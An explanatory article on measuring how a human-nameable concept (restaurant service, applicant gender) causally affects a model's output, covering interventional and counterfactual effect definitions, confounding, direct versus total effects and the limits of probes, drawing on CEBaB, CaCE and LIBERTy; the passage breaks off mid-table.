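# Measuring how a concept influences a model's output: interventional effects, counterfactual effects and their estimation from observational data

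## Why a concept's effect on a model cannot be read off the data

A concept-based explanation of a machine-learning model describes how much a property that people can name, such as the quality of a restaurant's food or the gender of a job applicant, changes the model's output. Many other explanations score each word of a text or each pixel of an image. These scores are of limited use to somebody who has to act on the output. For example, a recruiter who wants to know whether an applicant's gender affects a screening model's output can learn this only indirectly from a list of highlighted words, because many different words can indicate gender.

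An explanation of this kind is a causal claim. Saying that service matters to a rating model means that the model's ratings would have been different if the service had been different. Sorting many reviews by service and comparing the model's ratings cannot test this claim without further assumptions, for reasons that come from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effects of causes.

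### A review, a classifier and a causal graph

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) presents a benchmark of restaurant reviews for testing explanation methods. It gives the example "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," which is labelled positive for food and ambiance, negative for service, and unknown for noise, since the reviewer does not mention it. The review as a whole gets four stars out of five, and a version with a friendly waiter gets five. Suppose a sentiment classifier, trained to predict the star rating from the text, also outputs four for the original review. The question is how the rude waiter affected that output.

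The concept here is service, and a concept is a property of the situation behind the text that a person can name and that takes two or more values (here good, bad or not mentioned). The classifier is the model being explained. Because the concept belongs to the situation and not to the words, deleting "rude" from a review does not change the service the diner received.

Abraham and colleagues represent this process as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps cause the second. Two unrecorded background variables, U and V, stand for the state of the world, here a particular person's judgment of a particular restaurant. They give rise to the concepts (food, service, ambiance, noise), and the background and concepts together give rise to the text, X. The classifier converts the text into a numerical representation, from which it computes a score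 for each possible star rating. The background and concepts can therefore affect the output only through the text.

A graph shows what influences what. A structural causal model adds how. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in dividing its variables into two groups. Exogenous variables are background causes that the model does not itself explain, and researchers usually cannot observe them. Endogenous variables are all the others, and each of them has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and its own exogenous noise. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, need only two equations for the case of images. With a text X in place of the image, and a third line for the explained model f, they are:

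(C₀, …, Cₖ) = h(ε_C)

X = g(C₀, …, Cₖ, ε_X)

output = f(X)

The two ε terms are the exogenous noise, h is the process that determines how the food and the service turn out, and g is the process that turns a dinner into a written review. The first two lines, together with the probability distribution of the noise, make up the data-generating process. Anyone who has the model knows f completely, but in ordinary data nobody knows h or g.

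Variables in such a graph are often confounders or mediators. A confounder causes both a concept and the model's output, so the two vary together even when the concept doesn't affect the output. For instance, a good restaurant manager hires both good waiters and good cooks, so diners who are served well also tend to write about good food. A mediator is a variable through which a concept has part or all of its effect. In Toker and colleagues' simulated hiring process, gender influences an applicant's quality label only through mediators such as education and work experience.

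### Setting a concept and selecting for it

Goyal and colleagues illustrate the central distinction with street photographs. In their example, the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images, but the classifier has learned to recognize bicycles without relying on cars. It therefore predicts bicycles unusually often in pictures that contain cars, even though editing the cars out of pictures of bicycles hardly changes its output.

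Pearl writes the second procedure as do(C=c), which means setting concept C to the value c from outside. In the equations, this replaces whatever normally determines C with the constant c and leaves everything else unchanged. E[f(X) | C=c] is the model's average output over the cases in which C was c, and E[f(X) | do(C=c)] is its average output if C were set to c in every case. A confounder can make these two averages very different. Goyal and colleagues note that their version of the operation assumes that one can change a single concept without changing the others, which fails if, for example, two of the concepts exclude each other.

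With this notation the most common measure of an effect takes one line. The average treatment effect of a treatment T with two values on an outcome Y is

E[Y | do(T=1)] − E[Y | do(T=0)]

that is, the average outcome if everybody received the treatment minus the average outcome if nobody did. For a concept-based explanation the concept takes the place of the treatment and the model's output takes the place of the outcome, with some changes to the formula for concepts that have more than two values.

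A concept's effect on a model's output can differ from its effect on the quantity the model predicts. Abraham and colleagues compared reviews that differed only in service. Going from bad to good service raised the ratings that people gave by 0.98 stars on average, but it raised the ratings of BERT, a language model they had trained on the star-rating task, by 1.42. A concept can also affect the output when it has no effect on the predicted quantity. In a medical dataset that Toker and colleagues simulated, the disease causes the symptoms, so giving a patient a headache does not change the disease, but it shifted the predictions of every classifier they examined.

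The average treatment effect is an estimand, the theoretical quantity we want to know, defined before we choose any data or method. An estimator is a procedure for computing a value for the estimand from data. One estimator subtracts the average output on badly served diners' reviews from the average on well-served diners' reviews. Even if we compute this difference correctly on a million reviews, it can be the wrong number, because it may converge to something other than the estimand.

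Abraham and colleagues give two reasons why researchers cannot simply compute the average treatment effect. Researchers have no access to the process that generated the data, and they cannot observe the same subject under both interventions. Solving one of these problems does not solve the other.

### The process that made the data is hidden

An experiment by Goyal and colleagues shows that co-occurrence in the data can mislead about a concept's effect on a model. They generated images that each contained one bar, horizontal or vertical, red or green, and trained a network to classify the bar's orientation. In the first dataset, the colors were spread evenly across the two orientations. In the second, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Because they had generated the images, they could recolor any bar without changing its position or width and run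 the network again. The effect of color was zero in both datasets because, with enough training data, the network had learned to ignore it.

Suppose an analyst has only the second dataset and the network's outputs. If the two orientations are equally common and the network makes no mistakes, it answers "vertical" for 90% of the green bars and 10% of the red ones. Comparing these rates suggests that color has an effect of 80 percentage points, when its true effect is zero. Goyal and colleagues found a similar problem with TCAV, an established explanation method that represents a concept as a direction in the network's internal representation and measures how the output responds to movement in that direction. Color's TCAV score was zero on the first dataset and 1.0 on the second. They think the correlation between color and orientation is probably the cause.

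More images would not have helped the analyst. A network that looked at nothing but color, and gave every green bar a 90% probability of being vertical and every red bar a 10% probability, would have the same average output for each color as the network that ignores color, and no number of further images would make those averages differ. What settled the matter was control over the generating process, and for photographs or restaurant reviews nobody has that. Goyal and colleagues doubt that one can list all the confounders between a concept and a natural image, let alone correct for them. (There are conditions under which observed data do suffice, but they are assumptions about the process and have to come from somewhere other than the data.)

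The definition of the effect also includes the process g that generates the images. Goyal and colleagues point out that g might be the natural process by which cars come to be on a street, or a routine that pastes a fixed picture of a car into an existing photograph. These generally produce different images, so the effect of "a car" on the classifier can differ between them. The effect therefore has no single value until the process is specified.

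### Every diner has one dinner

Even if nothing about the process were hidden in this way, a second difficulty would remain, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the fundamental problem of causal inference. Holland considers a population of units, such as people, plots of land or pieces of laboratory equipment, each of which could be exposed to a treatment t or a control c. Each unit u has two potential responses, Yₜ(u) under treatment and Y_c(u) under control. The effect on that unit is the difference between them, so an effect is always relative to some alternative. Because a unit that gets the treatment does not get the control, nobody can observe both responses on the same unit. Holland attributes this framework to a 1974 paper by Donald Rubin, but acknowledges that Rubin would trace the ideas back to Fisher.

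The table below illustrates the problem with four invented diners. The last two columns contain the rating that a classifier gives, or would give, each diner's review.

| Diner | Service at the actual dinner | Model's rating of the review after good service | Model's rating of the review after bad service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 5 | ? |
| 2 | good | 4 | ? |
| 3 | bad | ? | 2 |
| 4 | bad | ? | 1 |

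Each row of the table is missing one of its two ratings. The observed ratings average 4.5 for good service and 1.5 for bad, a difference of three stars. If the missing ratings are, from top to bottom, 2, 1, 5 and 4, then good service raises every diner's rating by three stars, and the observed difference equals the effect of service. If they are 4, 3, 3 and 2, good service raises each rating by only one star. The other two stars arise because diners 1 and 2 went to better restaurants, whose ratings would have averaged 3.5 even with bad service. If the missing ratings are 5, 5, 1 and 1, good service slightly lowers the rating on average, so the observed ratings can't even determine whether the effect is positive or negative.

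Holland calls the observed difference between the groups the prima facie causal effect. He shows that when the effect is the same for every unit, the prima facie effect equals the average effect plus the gap that would have existed between the two groups if both had received the control. In the second version of the diners' table, the equation is 3 = 1 + (3.5 − 1.5). The gap depends on missing cells, so we cannot calculate it from the data and subtract it.

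Randomization can sometimes remove this bias. If a coin toss had decided which diners got the friendly waiter, the two groups would be alike on average in everything else, including the quality of the kitchen, and the simple difference between them would estimate the average effect. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, concluded that researchers should randomize whenever possible, and that carefully controlled nonrandomized data are in many cases a reasonable and necessary resort. Restaurant reviews are nonrandomized data. Even where randomization is possible, it recovers only the average effect, and the four outcomes marked with question marks remain unknown.

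### The text is missing, the model is not

In medicine, the empty cell is the patient's outcome itself. On the textbook page *8.2 Problem of causal inference*, Stef van Buuren imagines a patient named Joyce who gets the standard treatment and lives for another four years. With a new surgery, she would have died after one. Her doctors can never observe that second outcome, because the same patient cannot both have the surgery and get the standard treatment instead.

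Doctors can partly get around this by giving one patient both treatments in turn, in an N-of-1 trial. But the first treatment may still be affecting the patient when the second begins. *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (2024) describes researchers' disagreement about whether randomizing the order solves this carryover problem.

Both potential responses are much easier to observe in a trained model. Holland notes that flicking a light switch on and off seems to reveal both responses, but that this conclusion rests on two assumptions. The response must not depend on when one tests, and the first test must not affect the second. Both assumptions hold practically by construction for a classifier with fixed weights, because it gives the same text the same scores every time and carries nothing over from one review to the next. A chatbot that samples its answers at random or remembers earlier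 conversations needs more care. In their causal graph, Goyal and colleagues draw a thick arrow from image to output because they have access to that mechanism, and thin arrows from the concepts to the image.

So a question mark in the diners' table marks a rating that is missing because the review is missing. The model could rate the review that diner 1 would have written after bad service in a fraction of a second, so all of the difficulty is in obtaining that review. Toker and colleagues call the text that would have resulted had the concept been different and every exogenous variable the same the "textual counterfactual", and the explained model's output for that text the "prediction counterfactual".

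That improves on Joyce's situation, because a person can write a text, and Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write such texts. However, changing "but rude waiter" to "and friendly waiter" produces a plausible review, not necessarily the one this diner would have written if the waiter had been friendly. The diner might have stayed for dessert and praised it, forgiven the noise, or not written a review at all. Toker and colleagues therefore treat effects computed from human edits as approximations to effects that remain unobserved.

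Holland would object to even asking some of these questions. He holds that a cause must be something to which each unit could have been exposed, so a student's schooling can be a cause of a test score but the student's race or gender cannot. On that view, it makes no sense to ask how a screening model would have rated this applicant had she been a man. The objection is weak for the simulated hiring process of Toker and colleagues, where gender is a variable in a program that can be run again with another value. It has some force for a real applicant. The person asking must at least say what would have been different, whether only the name at the top of the CV or also the education and jobs listed below it.

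### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The question "how much does service matter to this model?" can mean three different things, which correspond to the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. At the lowest level, association, we ask whether reviews by well-served diners get higher ratings from the model than reviews by badly served ones. We can answer this directly from observed data, and for the four diners the difference is three stars. At the next level, intervention, we ask what happens if we set the concept, such as how the model's average rating would change if every diner got good service instead of bad. The average treatment effect belongs to this level. At the highest level, counterfactuals, we ask what would have happened in a particular case, given everything that was true of it. For example, diner 1 got good service and the model gave her review five stars, so we might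 ask how many stars it would have given had the waiter been rude.

An answer at one level does not generally determine the answer at the next level up. The diners example shows this for the first step, where the same three-star difference was compatible with average effects of three stars, one star and slightly below zero. For the second step, van Buuren's companion page *8.1 Need for individual causal effects* gives an invented table of eight patients with both outcomes filled in for each. The new surgery changes their remaining years of life by +1, −6, −3, −3, −3, −5, +2 and +1, an average loss of two years. A perfect randomized trial in a large population of such patients would show that loss and lead to advice against the surgery, even though three of the eight would live longer with it.

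The same can happen with a model. When the service improves, a classifier might raise its rating for some reviews and lower it for others, perhaps because it treats praise of the waiter in an otherwise hostile review as sarcasm. The average effect could then be near zero even though the concept changes almost every individual output. With the missing text for each case, one can calculate the individual effects and average them, but one cannot recover the individual effects from the average alone. Holland warns that the average may be irrelevant to a question about a single case, however carefully it is estimated.

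## Choosing the quantity that answers the question

A single number for how much service matters to a rating model is ambiguous until someone states which effect it measures. Social scientists have the same problem when they study people. In *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), Lundberg and colleagues argue that researchers take much more care over how they estimate a quantity than over how they define it. They want authors to define the theoretical estimand without reference to any statistical model, then link it to a quantity that data could reveal under stated assumptions, and only then turn to the data.

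*Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, which follows their scheme, splits a theoretical estimand into two components. The unit-specific quantity is what one would measure for each unit, such as the effect of low birth weight on one person's inflammation at age 21. The target population is the set of units in question. For a concept-based explanation, a unit is a case, such as one dinner and the resulting review, and the unit-specific quantity is the change in the model's output when the concept changes. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) lists more things to settle before choosing an estimator, including the summary measure, which is the rule for combining many units into one figure. Two people who agree on the cases and on the effect in each one can still report different numbers if they combine the effects differently.

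### One case, all cases, or size alone

Abraham and colleagues distinguish three questions about a concept, which they illustrate with food quality. The first is how the model's output for one actual review would have changed if the food at that dinner had been bad instead of good. The second is how the same change affects the output on average, across all the dinners that lead to reviews. The third is how large the effect of food is, whatever its direction.

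The question about one dinner calls for the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE. If x is the actual text, u is the background of the case, and the concept C changes from c to c′, then

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C=c′, U=u)] − f(x)

The first term is the model's expected output for a review of the same dinner with the concept changed. It is an expectation because fixing u need not fix the review's exact wording. The second term is the model's actual output. If a classifier gives the lobster review with the rude waiter four stars but would have given five stars to the review written after friendly service, the individual effect of that change is one star.

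The question about dinners in general calls for the average effect, which Goyal and colleagues named the causal concept effect, or CaCE:

CaCE(c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C=c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C=c)]

As they point out, this is the average treatment effect under another name. They defined it for a concept that is either present or absent, then extended it to concepts with several values by comparing two values at a time. They also suggest a single figure for each starting value, the average effect of changing it to each of the other values. This average can mislead when the effects have opposite signs. In Abraham and colleagues' BERT model, going from no mention of the food to good food raises the rating by 0.82 stars on average, and going from no mention to bad food lowers it by 1.00. These effects nearly cancel when averaged, although food affects the model's ratings more than any of the other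 three concepts.

The absolute causal concept effect, or ACaCE, avoids this problem and answers the question about size:

ACaCE(C) = average of |CaCE(c → c′)| over all pairs of values of C

Abraham and colleagues take absolute values because reversing a change in the concept reverses the sign of its average effect, so the two would cancel in a sum. With BERT's published averages, the ACaCE of food is (1.90 + 1.00 + 0.82) / 3, or 1.24 stars. The same calculation gives 0.92 for service, 0.85 for ambiance and 0.47 for noise. Having one number per concept makes the concepts easy to rank, but taking absolute values removes the direction in which each concept pushes the rating.

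### Why an average needs less than an individual effect

The average effect is interventional. It compares the model's average output across the population under two rules for setting the concept. The two averages can come from different diners, so randomization is enough to estimate the effect. The individual effect is counterfactual because it compares the model's outputs for two versions of the same dinner, only one of which happened.

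Counterfactual questions can be about groups as well as individuals. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) writes questions about either as the probability of an output under an intervention, given some observation o. With no observation, the question is interventional. If o picks out a subgroup whose members share a prediction, the question can be counterfactual.

Suppose a regulator asks how many of the applicants over fifty whom a screening model rejected would have been accepted if they had had a university degree. The regulator has selected people by the model's decision and is asking whether that decision would have been different. An experiment on new applicants over fifty would estimate the effect of a degree in that age group, but not among those the model rejected, who may differ from the rest in ways that make a degree matter more or less. None of the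 three questions in Abraham and colleagues' appendix covers this case, although it seems a natural question after a series of complaints.

### Who asks which question

A rejected applicant who wants to know about her own application needs an individual effect, because gender may have affected her result even if it makes little difference on average. A company deciding whether to use the model mostly needs average effects over the people who will apply. An auditor with many attributes to check may first want to know which ones change the output most, in either direction.

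The two groups of researchers who defined these quantities had different users in mind. Goyal and colleagues prioritized global explanations, which describe how a model behaves over a whole class of inputs. They accepted that explanations of single predictions are important for investigating those predictions, but considered global ones more informative about a model's overall robustness and whether to deploy it. They also thought global methods needed fixing more, because concepts that occur together are especially likely to distort a summary of a whole dataset. In their view, most local methods for images avoid this problem because they explain an output by the image's pixels, which completely determine it.

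This last argument does not apply to the individual effect of a concept. To find out what the model would have output for one diner's review if the service had been better, we must know what else in the review would have changed, and we cannot determine that from the input alone.

Abraham and colleagues put the individual effect first because they think the most practical question in explainable AI is why a model produced its output for an actual input. They score explanation methods on individual effects only. Individual effects are also more informative than the average, because one can compute the average from them but can't recover them from it. But they require the missing second text for each case, which a company doesn't need if it only wants to choose between two screening models. Which effect to put first therefore depends on who is asking, and neither paper gives the other's audience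 a good reason to change its priority.

### When effects cancel

Suppose an auditor is examining a screening model that outputs the probability of inviting an applicant to an interview. Half the applications are for nursing jobs and half for engineering jobs. Changing the applicant from a man to a woman raises the probability by 0.4 for every nursing application and lowers it by 0.4 for every engineering application.

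| Applications | Output if a man | Output if a woman | Individual effect | Absolute individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| Engineering | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

The average effect, CaCE, is zero. ACaCE is also zero. Gender has only two values in this example, so ACaCE is the absolute value of a single CaCE. An auditor who relied on ACaCE would conclude that gender has no effect on this model's output, even though it has a large effect on every application.

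In this case, the auditor needs the average of the absolute individual effects, E|ICaCE|, which is 0.4. ACaCE averages over cases before taking absolute values, so effects in opposite directions cancel, whereas E|ICaCE| takes absolute values first. For the same cases and the same change in the concept, ACaCE can therefore never exceed E|ICaCE|, and the two are equal only if no two cases have effects of opposite sign.

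The name "absolute causal concept effect" (ACaCE) makes this easy to miss. The absolute value prevents cancellation between opposite changes in the concept, but not between applicants. In their appendix, Abraham and colleagues define but do not use an error score for ACaCE that takes absolute values before averaging for the explanation method, but after averaging for the true effect. A method that got every application in the table exactly right would therefore have an error of 0.4.

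Toker and colleagues use the mean absolute individual effect as their sensitivity score. Their models output a probability for each of several classes, and they sum the absolute changes over all the classes before averaging over cases. This counts any shift in probability twice, because one class loses what another gains. If the screening model output a probability of inviting and a probability of rejecting, its sensitivity to gender would be 0.8 instead of 0.4. The score ranges from 0 to 2, and a score of 1 means that, on average, half of the probability moves to other classes.

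Toker and colleagues also compute an importance score for each concept that, like ACaCE, takes absolute values only after averaging over cases, so opposite effects can cancel. For three combinations of model and dataset, they list the three most important concepts by this score. Ranking the concepts by sensitivity gives the same three in the same order in all three cases, so cancellation was evidently too weak to change the top of those lists. This is only mildly reassuring, because the data came from simulations and a model could plausibly prefer women for some jobs and men for others.

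The mean absolute effect has its own weakness. When a language model rewrites a CV to change the applicant's gender, it may also change phrases unrelated to gender. Any resulting shift in the output adds to the mean absolute effect, whatever its direction, whereas such shifts tend to cancel in the average effect. A small mean absolute effect may therefore reflect only incidental rewording. An auditor who has the individual effects should look at their distribution, which shows both problems, before reducing them to a single number.

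### The effect on the model and the effect in the world

Concepts other than service also affect BERT differently from how they affect people's ratings. Abraham and colleagues measured both effects for all four aspects of a dinner, and the table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Concept | Change in people's ratings | Change in BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
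| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

An explanation of BERT should give 1.42 for service. The figure of 0.98 describes how people rate restaurants, so an explanation that gave it would be wrong about BERT. A reader who knows restaurants could easily reward this mistake by accident, because they will tend to find the human figure more plausible. Toker and colleagues state explicitly that an explanation's faithfulness is judged only against the model it explains, whether that model's behavior comes from real causal relationships or from accidental correlations in its training data. For the same reason, they don't think it matters for their purpose that their simulated hiring process only roughly resembles real hiring.

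Abraham and colleagues conclude from these results that BERT has captured the real-world effects. The effects of the four concepts do have the same order in BERT's ratings as in people's, and those of food and noise are roughly the same size. But BERT's response to service is 45% larger than people's, and its response to ambiance is 37% larger. When an edit removes a complaint about the food without replacing it with praise, BERT's rating rises by 1.00 stars on average, while people's rises by 1.37.

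These comparisons are less precise than the decimals suggest, because they depend on the target population. On any fixed set of reviews, the effect of going from bad food to good food must equal the effect of going from bad food to no mention plus the effect of going from no mention to good food. In the human ratings, the two steps add up to 1.37 + 1.02 = 2.39 stars, but the direct change is only 1.84. The totals differ because the averages cover different reviews, with 898 pairs for the direct change and about 1,300 for each step. The choice of reviews can therefore change an effect by half a star, which is more than the 0.44 stars that separate BERT from people on service. Some of that gap could also come from averaging over different reviews, since the human figures combine the training, development and test reviews, while the BERT figures presumably come from held-out reviews only.

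The measured effect also depends on the choice of output. BERT gives a probability to each star rating, but Abraham and colleagues used only the most probable rating. If better service lowers the probability of four stars but leaves it the most probable rating, the effect is zero by this measure but not by one that uses the full probabilities.

### How much race, gender and age move five models

Toker and colleagues applied their sensitivity score to five language models on two simulated tasks in which demographic concepts matter. In one, a model reads an interview between a human-resources representative and a nurse and predicts the nurse's risk of violence at work. In the other, it rates applicants from the personal statements in their CVs. The researchers trained DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on the simulated data and only prompted Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o. Because they had written the simulations,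 they could also compute each concept's true effect on the outcome the models had to predict.

| Data and concept | True effect in the simulation | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 | T5 | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.224 | 0.691 | 0.421 | 0.350 |
| Violence: gender | 1.271 | 0.594 | 0.227 | 1.314 | 0.743 | 1.192 |
| Violence: age | 1.154 | 0.300 | 0.226 | 1.045 | 0.512 | 0.758 |
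| CV: race | 0.636 | 0.417 | 0.374 | 0.522 | 0.742 | 0.715 |
| CV: gender | 0.369 | 0.208 | 0.283 | 0.361 | 0.398 | 0.432 |
| CV: age | 0.913 | 0.355 | 0.397 | 0.503 | 0.513 | 0.613 |

GPT-4o's score is below the true effect in five of the six rows, and for age in the violence data it is about a quarter of the true effect. The exception is race in the violence data, where GPT-4o's score is 0.724 against a true effect of 0.484, the highest of the five models. The score does not show which nurses GPT-4o considered to be at greater risk, because it leaves out the direction of each change.

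Toker and colleagues conjecture that Llama and GPT-4o score low because of deliberate choices in post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model's behavior after its initial training. They did not run the obvious test, which is to compare either model with its version from before post-training.

Their full results give some reason to doubt that the models have learned to disregard race and gender in particular. GPT-4o is also insensitive to things that no developer would have trained it to ignore, including a nurse's type of license (0.279 against a true 0.572) and years of experience (0.256 against 0.613), and an applicant's professional certificates (0.227 against 0.599). Its score for socioeconomic status, which the prompt treats as demographic, is slightly above the true effect. Llama's scores in the violence data lie between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven concepts, including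 the department where the nurse works, whose true effect is 1.232. Llama seems to hardly respond to the contents of the interview, and its scores might even reflect the incidental rewording described above.

The prompts also make the scores harder to interpret. The CV prompt instructed GPT-4o to use both professional and demographic information, and the interview prompt listed gender, age and race among factors known to be linked to workplace violence. A low score despite such a prompt is somewhat better evidence of a trained reluctance than a low score without one. But the interview prompt might be why the score for race in the violence data is so high, and a recruiter who used a different prompt could get quite different scores.

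It's also unclear whether GPT-4o's scores should match the true effects. GPT-4o wasn't trained on data from the simulations, so it had no way to learn how much race matters in them. Toker and colleagues make that comparison only for models trained on the data, and find that Qwen-2.5 reflects the simulated causal structure most accurately among them. In hiring, a match may also be undesirable. If the simulated quality rating depends on race, a model that reproduces this dependence is accurate about the simulation but, by most people's standards, unfair to the applicants.

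### What a probe measures

Researchers often study concepts inside a model with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes at each of its layers. A probe measures whether the concept can be decoded from the activations, which is an association. It does not measure how the output would change if the concept changed, and a probe can be highly accurate even when that effect is zero. For example, a probe might be able to tell from BERT's activations whether a review praises the service. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who conclude from such a result that BERT "uses" service have changed the estimand without saying so.

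In Goyal and colleagues' experiment with colored bars, for example, the network ignored color when classifying bars as horizontal or vertical. Its early layers may well have carried color, since color is in the pixels, and a probe on those layers would then identify it almost perfectly. In the dataset where most vertical bars were green, a probe could even predict color well from a layer that carried only orientation.

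Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, in which a language model declines a harmful request. Suppose a probe predicts from the activations h at some layer whether the model will refuse, so that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal). This supports the claim that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. To rule this out, researchers can replace the activations with other values, leave the rest of the computation alone and compare p(refusal | do(h)) with the usual rate. A change shows that intervening at that layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. Other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and the result may not hold for new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

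Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a linear probe was highly accurate, but steering the activations along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behavior. They also mention a rival position, pragmatic interpretability, which holds that researchers should work toward measurable proxies and judge methods by their usefulness instead of trying to explain the model's internals. They regard their framework as complementary, since a causal analysis can indicate when success on a proxy should carry over to new conditions.

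When the purpose is detection, the association is the right estimand, at least as long as the inputs stay similar to those the probe was trained on. For example, someone who wants an alarm that goes off when a model is about to refuse needs an accurate prediction. The association is the wrong estimand for determining what to change to prevent the refusal, or whether an applicant's gender affected her rating.

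Replacing activations does not answer the applicant's question either, although it is a real intervention. It sets the model's activations, do(h), whereas the concept effects involve setting an attribute of the applicant, do(C), and the two can have different effects on the output. The substituted activations might be ones that no actual CV would produce, or they might encode other concepts along with gender.

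*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) reports decodability and effects separately for aircraft-control models whose internal representation has a slot for each concept. Concept accuracy measures how well the model's concepts agree with the labels in the data. A second measure captures how much a concept's slot changes the output when a different concept changes. The inactive concept should contribute almost nothing to the effect, but a model with high concept accuracy can still fail this test.

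## Deciding what changes with the concept and what stays fixed

An individual effect concerns "the same case" under another value of the concept, but that phrase is ambiguous. If a rejected female applicant had been a man, he might also have had more schooling or different jobs. Even with the same schooling and jobs, he might have written a longer or blander personal statement. Researchers have to decide which of the applicant's other attributes may change with gender and how much of the unrecorded background to hold fixed.

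### Total and direct effects

In Toker and colleagues' simulated hiring process, gender influences the quality label only through education, which in turn affects work experience. But the equation that produces the CV's text takes every concept as an input, including gender. A screening model that reads the text can therefore react to a phrase such as "as a woman in engineering", or to the degree and jobs that gender helped to determine.

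A concept's total effect is the change in the model's output when the concept changes and everything downstream of it changes as it normally would. Its direct effect is the change in output when the concept changes but its mediators are held at their actual values.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Let G be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. Being a man adds one year of higher education (E), and each year of education adds two years of work experience (W). The CV states all three, and the screening model computes

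score = 40 + 2G + 5E + W

The applicant is a woman with three years of higher education and nine years of experience.

| Version of the applicant | G | E | W | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she is | 0 | 3 | 9 | 64 | |
| A man, with education and experience following | 1 | 4 | 11 | 73 | +9 (total effect) |
| A man with her education and experience | 1 | 3 | 9 | 66 | +2 (direct effect) |

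The other seven points pass through the mediators. Five come from the extra year of education and two from the two years of experience that go with it.

This sum depends on the score being linear. Suppose the model also gave men one additional point per year of education. The direct effect would then be five points at her actual three years of education, but six points if we held education and experience at the levels she would have had as a man. So to define a direct effect, we have to state which mediators are fixed and at what levels.

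Toker and colleagues measure total effects, which limits what their results can show about gender. A model that had learned the simulation perfectly would respond to the education and ignore the word "woman", but a model that did the opposite could still have a total effect of the right size.

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) give a practical rule for approximating the counterfactual text. To estimate the direct effect, researchers hold the mediators fixed along with the other concepts that must stay the same, but they let the mediators change when estimating the total effect.

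It is less clear whether following this rule gives better estimates. Toker and colleagues had the language model Gemini rewrite simulated CVs under several instructions and compared the resulting effects with the true total effects. They judged the best instruction to be the one that fixed the confounders and let the mediators vary. But in their averages, the instruction to fix every other concept had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and ranked the effects of different changes more accurately. One plausible reason is that Gemini had to predict how education responds to gender in a simulation it had no access to. Under the simulation's equations, switching an applicant's gender changes their education level in at most about 40% of cases, so leaving education unchanged is often correct even for the total effect.

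### Changing one concept alone

The effect that Goyal and colleagues defined for images is a direct effect. Their equations generate all the concepts together and then overwrite one, so the others keep their values. For example, if busy traffic keeps cyclists off a street, editing the cars out of the image adds no bicycles, although a street without cars would have attracted some. When no concept influences another, as with the color and orientation of their generated bars, the direct and total effects are the same.

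Changing one concept alone may be impossible when concepts exclude each other. Goyal and colleagues' list of possible concepts includes two that nearly do, "night time" and "brightness above some threshold". Turning a sunny street into a night scene without changing its brightness would produce an image rarely found among real photographs. If the concepts were "day" and "night", no image could change to night while "day" stayed fixed, so the direct effect of night on a daytime photograph would be undefined.

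Sometimes a better list of concepts solves the problem. "Day" and "night" can become two values of one concept, time of day, just as good and bad service are two values of service. But this doesn't help when two concepts conflict and both are worth keeping. For example, an applicant of fifty may have twenty-five years of work experience. To find the direct effect of changing her age to twenty-five, we would have to keep her experience fixed and give the model an impossible CV, in which a twenty-five-year-old has worked for twenty-five years. The total effect avoids this problem because her experience decreases with her age.

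In restaurant reviews, the wording can tie concepts together. Abraham and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write the review that would have been written if one aspect of the dinner had been different and everything else the same, and their graph has no arrows between the four aspects. One pair of edits is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The editing goals for the two differ only in ambiance, which goes from negative to not mentioned. But the median rating people gave rises from one star to five, because the editor reversed the verdict on the whole afternoon. With a review this short, the editor probably couldn't have done much better while keeping a verdict in it.

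### Three versions of the same background

Once we have decided how to treat the other concepts, we still have to decide how to treat the background. After a dinner with friendly service, the same diner could have written two lines or twenty, and the classifier might rate the two reviews differently. The three papers that define an individual effect for text all subtract the model's actual output, f(x), but from different quantities.

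| Definition | Expected output under the new value c′ | Held fixed | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | E[f(X) \| do(C=c′, U=u)] | The state of affairs U | Any remaining variation in the text |
| Gat and colleagues | E[f(X′) \| x, do(C=c′)] | The observed text x, as evidence | Backgrounds that could have produced x |
| Toker and colleagues | E[f(X) \| do(C=c′, ε)] | Every exogenous variable ε | Nothing |

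Abraham and colleagues fix only U, the diner's judgment of the restaurant, and say little about the other background variable, V. Gat and colleagues, who use the same graph, suggest that V may account for style, syntax and length. If so, the definition that fixes only U holds the diner and the meal constant but averages over all the ways the diner might have written about the meal.

Conditioning on the observed text keeps more fixed. A review that is one terse sentence is evidence about both the dinner and how its author writes, so terse versions of the missing review, X′, get more weight.

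Suppose a diner is equally likely to write a brief or a long review, whatever the service, and the classifier would rate the possible reviews of this dinner as follows.

| Service | Brief review | Long review | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
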